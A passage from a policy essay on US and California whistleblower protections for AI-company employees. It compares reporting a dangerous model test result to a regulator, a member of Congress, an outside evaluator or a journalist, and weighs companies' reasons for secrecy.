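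Neither proposal seemed close to passing. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### One test result, four recipients

Suppose a safety researcher employed by a large AI company in California has a test result like the one Bullock and Arnold describe. The researcher received it in the ordinary course of work, the company has not disclosed it, and managers have ignored the researcher's warnings. Those warnings may themselves be legally protected if they described a catastrophic danger or a violation of law.

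**A regulator** is the safest choice. If the test shows that the model could do more than $1 billion of damage without human supervision, SB 53 protects a report to the state attorney general. SB 53 also lets anyone report safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but it does not name that office among the recipients of protected reports about dangers. If the likely damage is only tens of millions of dollars, the researcher needs a violation of law to report. A false statement to customers or investors might be one, and the researcher could report it under California's general whistleblower law or to the SEC. If the company has only kept quiet about a danger of that size, the researcher may have no protection and no immunity for disclosing trade secrets in the report.

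Reporting to **a member of Congress** is riskier. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" but does not define the term, and a court might decide that it means an agency rather than one legislator. The law on government contractors names members of Congress, and so does Sarbanes-Oxley, which applies if the company is public and the report concerns fraud on shareholders. Grassley's bill would remove the doubt. The constitutional clause that protected Henry Waxman when he received Williams's papers would protect the member of Congress, but it would not stop the company from firing the researcher.

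**An outside evaluator** is not a government body, even if it knows far more about AI than most regulators. If the company has authorised the researcher to share results with the evaluator, the researcher is doing their job and does not need whistleblower protection. Without that permission, neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects the disclosure. The evaluator's own staff may also lack protection if they discover the danger themselves, because Grassley's bill defines an employer as someone who pays for the work, and many evaluators take no money from the companies they test. Gitau and colleagues want to protect anyone a company gives access to under a written agreement.

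**A journalist** may know how to get the danger fixed quickly, but the researcher would have almost no legal protection for talking to one. California's laws, the SEC rule, the trade-secret immunity and Grassley's bill don't cover disclosures to the press. The researcher could ask for anonymity, but if the company worked out who the source was, it could fire the researcher and sue.

Gitau and colleagues would protect disclosure to the public if official channels had failed, would be futile, or would be too slow to prevent an imminent and serious danger. They call letting employees go directly to the public unprecedented in the United States, which is true for most private employees but not for federal employees. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert.

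The researcher would benefit from seeing a lawyer first. The 2016 immunity covers a confidential conversation with a lawyer about a suspected violation, and the lawyer can then decide which law, if any, the company may have broken.

### The case for secrecy

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than tobacco companies had. Their confidential information includes details of their computer systems, test reports that could show criminals how to make a model carry out cyberattacks, and training methods that rivals would pay well for. Bullock and Arnold, who support Grassley's bill, accept that a badly drafted law could let disgruntled employees take valuable secrets to competitors.

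This is a strong argument against a general right to publish internal documents, but a weaker one against confidential reports to government. A regulator can learn that a test went badly without receiving the model or instructions for repeating the attack. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. Companies that publish safety documents under SB 53 can redact sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Grassley's bill would also help companies protect their secrets by letting employees report weak defences against theft.

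Officials can leak documents, as Waxman's staff may have done with Williams's papers, and no whistleblower law can rule that out. But a company has an interest in calling a document sensitive when it is merely embarrassing, and if only the company can decide which it is, outsiders cannot tell the difference. Koch et al. make a similar complaint about voluntary safety commitments, which let a company share what it likes and hide the rest.

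Companies can also rightly say that one researcher may misunderstand a preliminary result or lack information that managers have. This is a good reason to begin with an internal report, but not to punish someone for an honest mistake. Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill require only a reasonable belief. A regulator who receives a mistaken warning can ask the company for its side, which a newspaper's readers may never hear.

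The industry has been divided over these laws. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 listed Anthropic as a supporter and two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. The two groups opposed the bill as a whole and may not have objected to its whistleblower protections. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Chamber of Progress called for such standards in November 2026. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold had found little industry resistance to Grassley's bill, perhaps because it would cost a company almost nothing unless it retaliated against someone.
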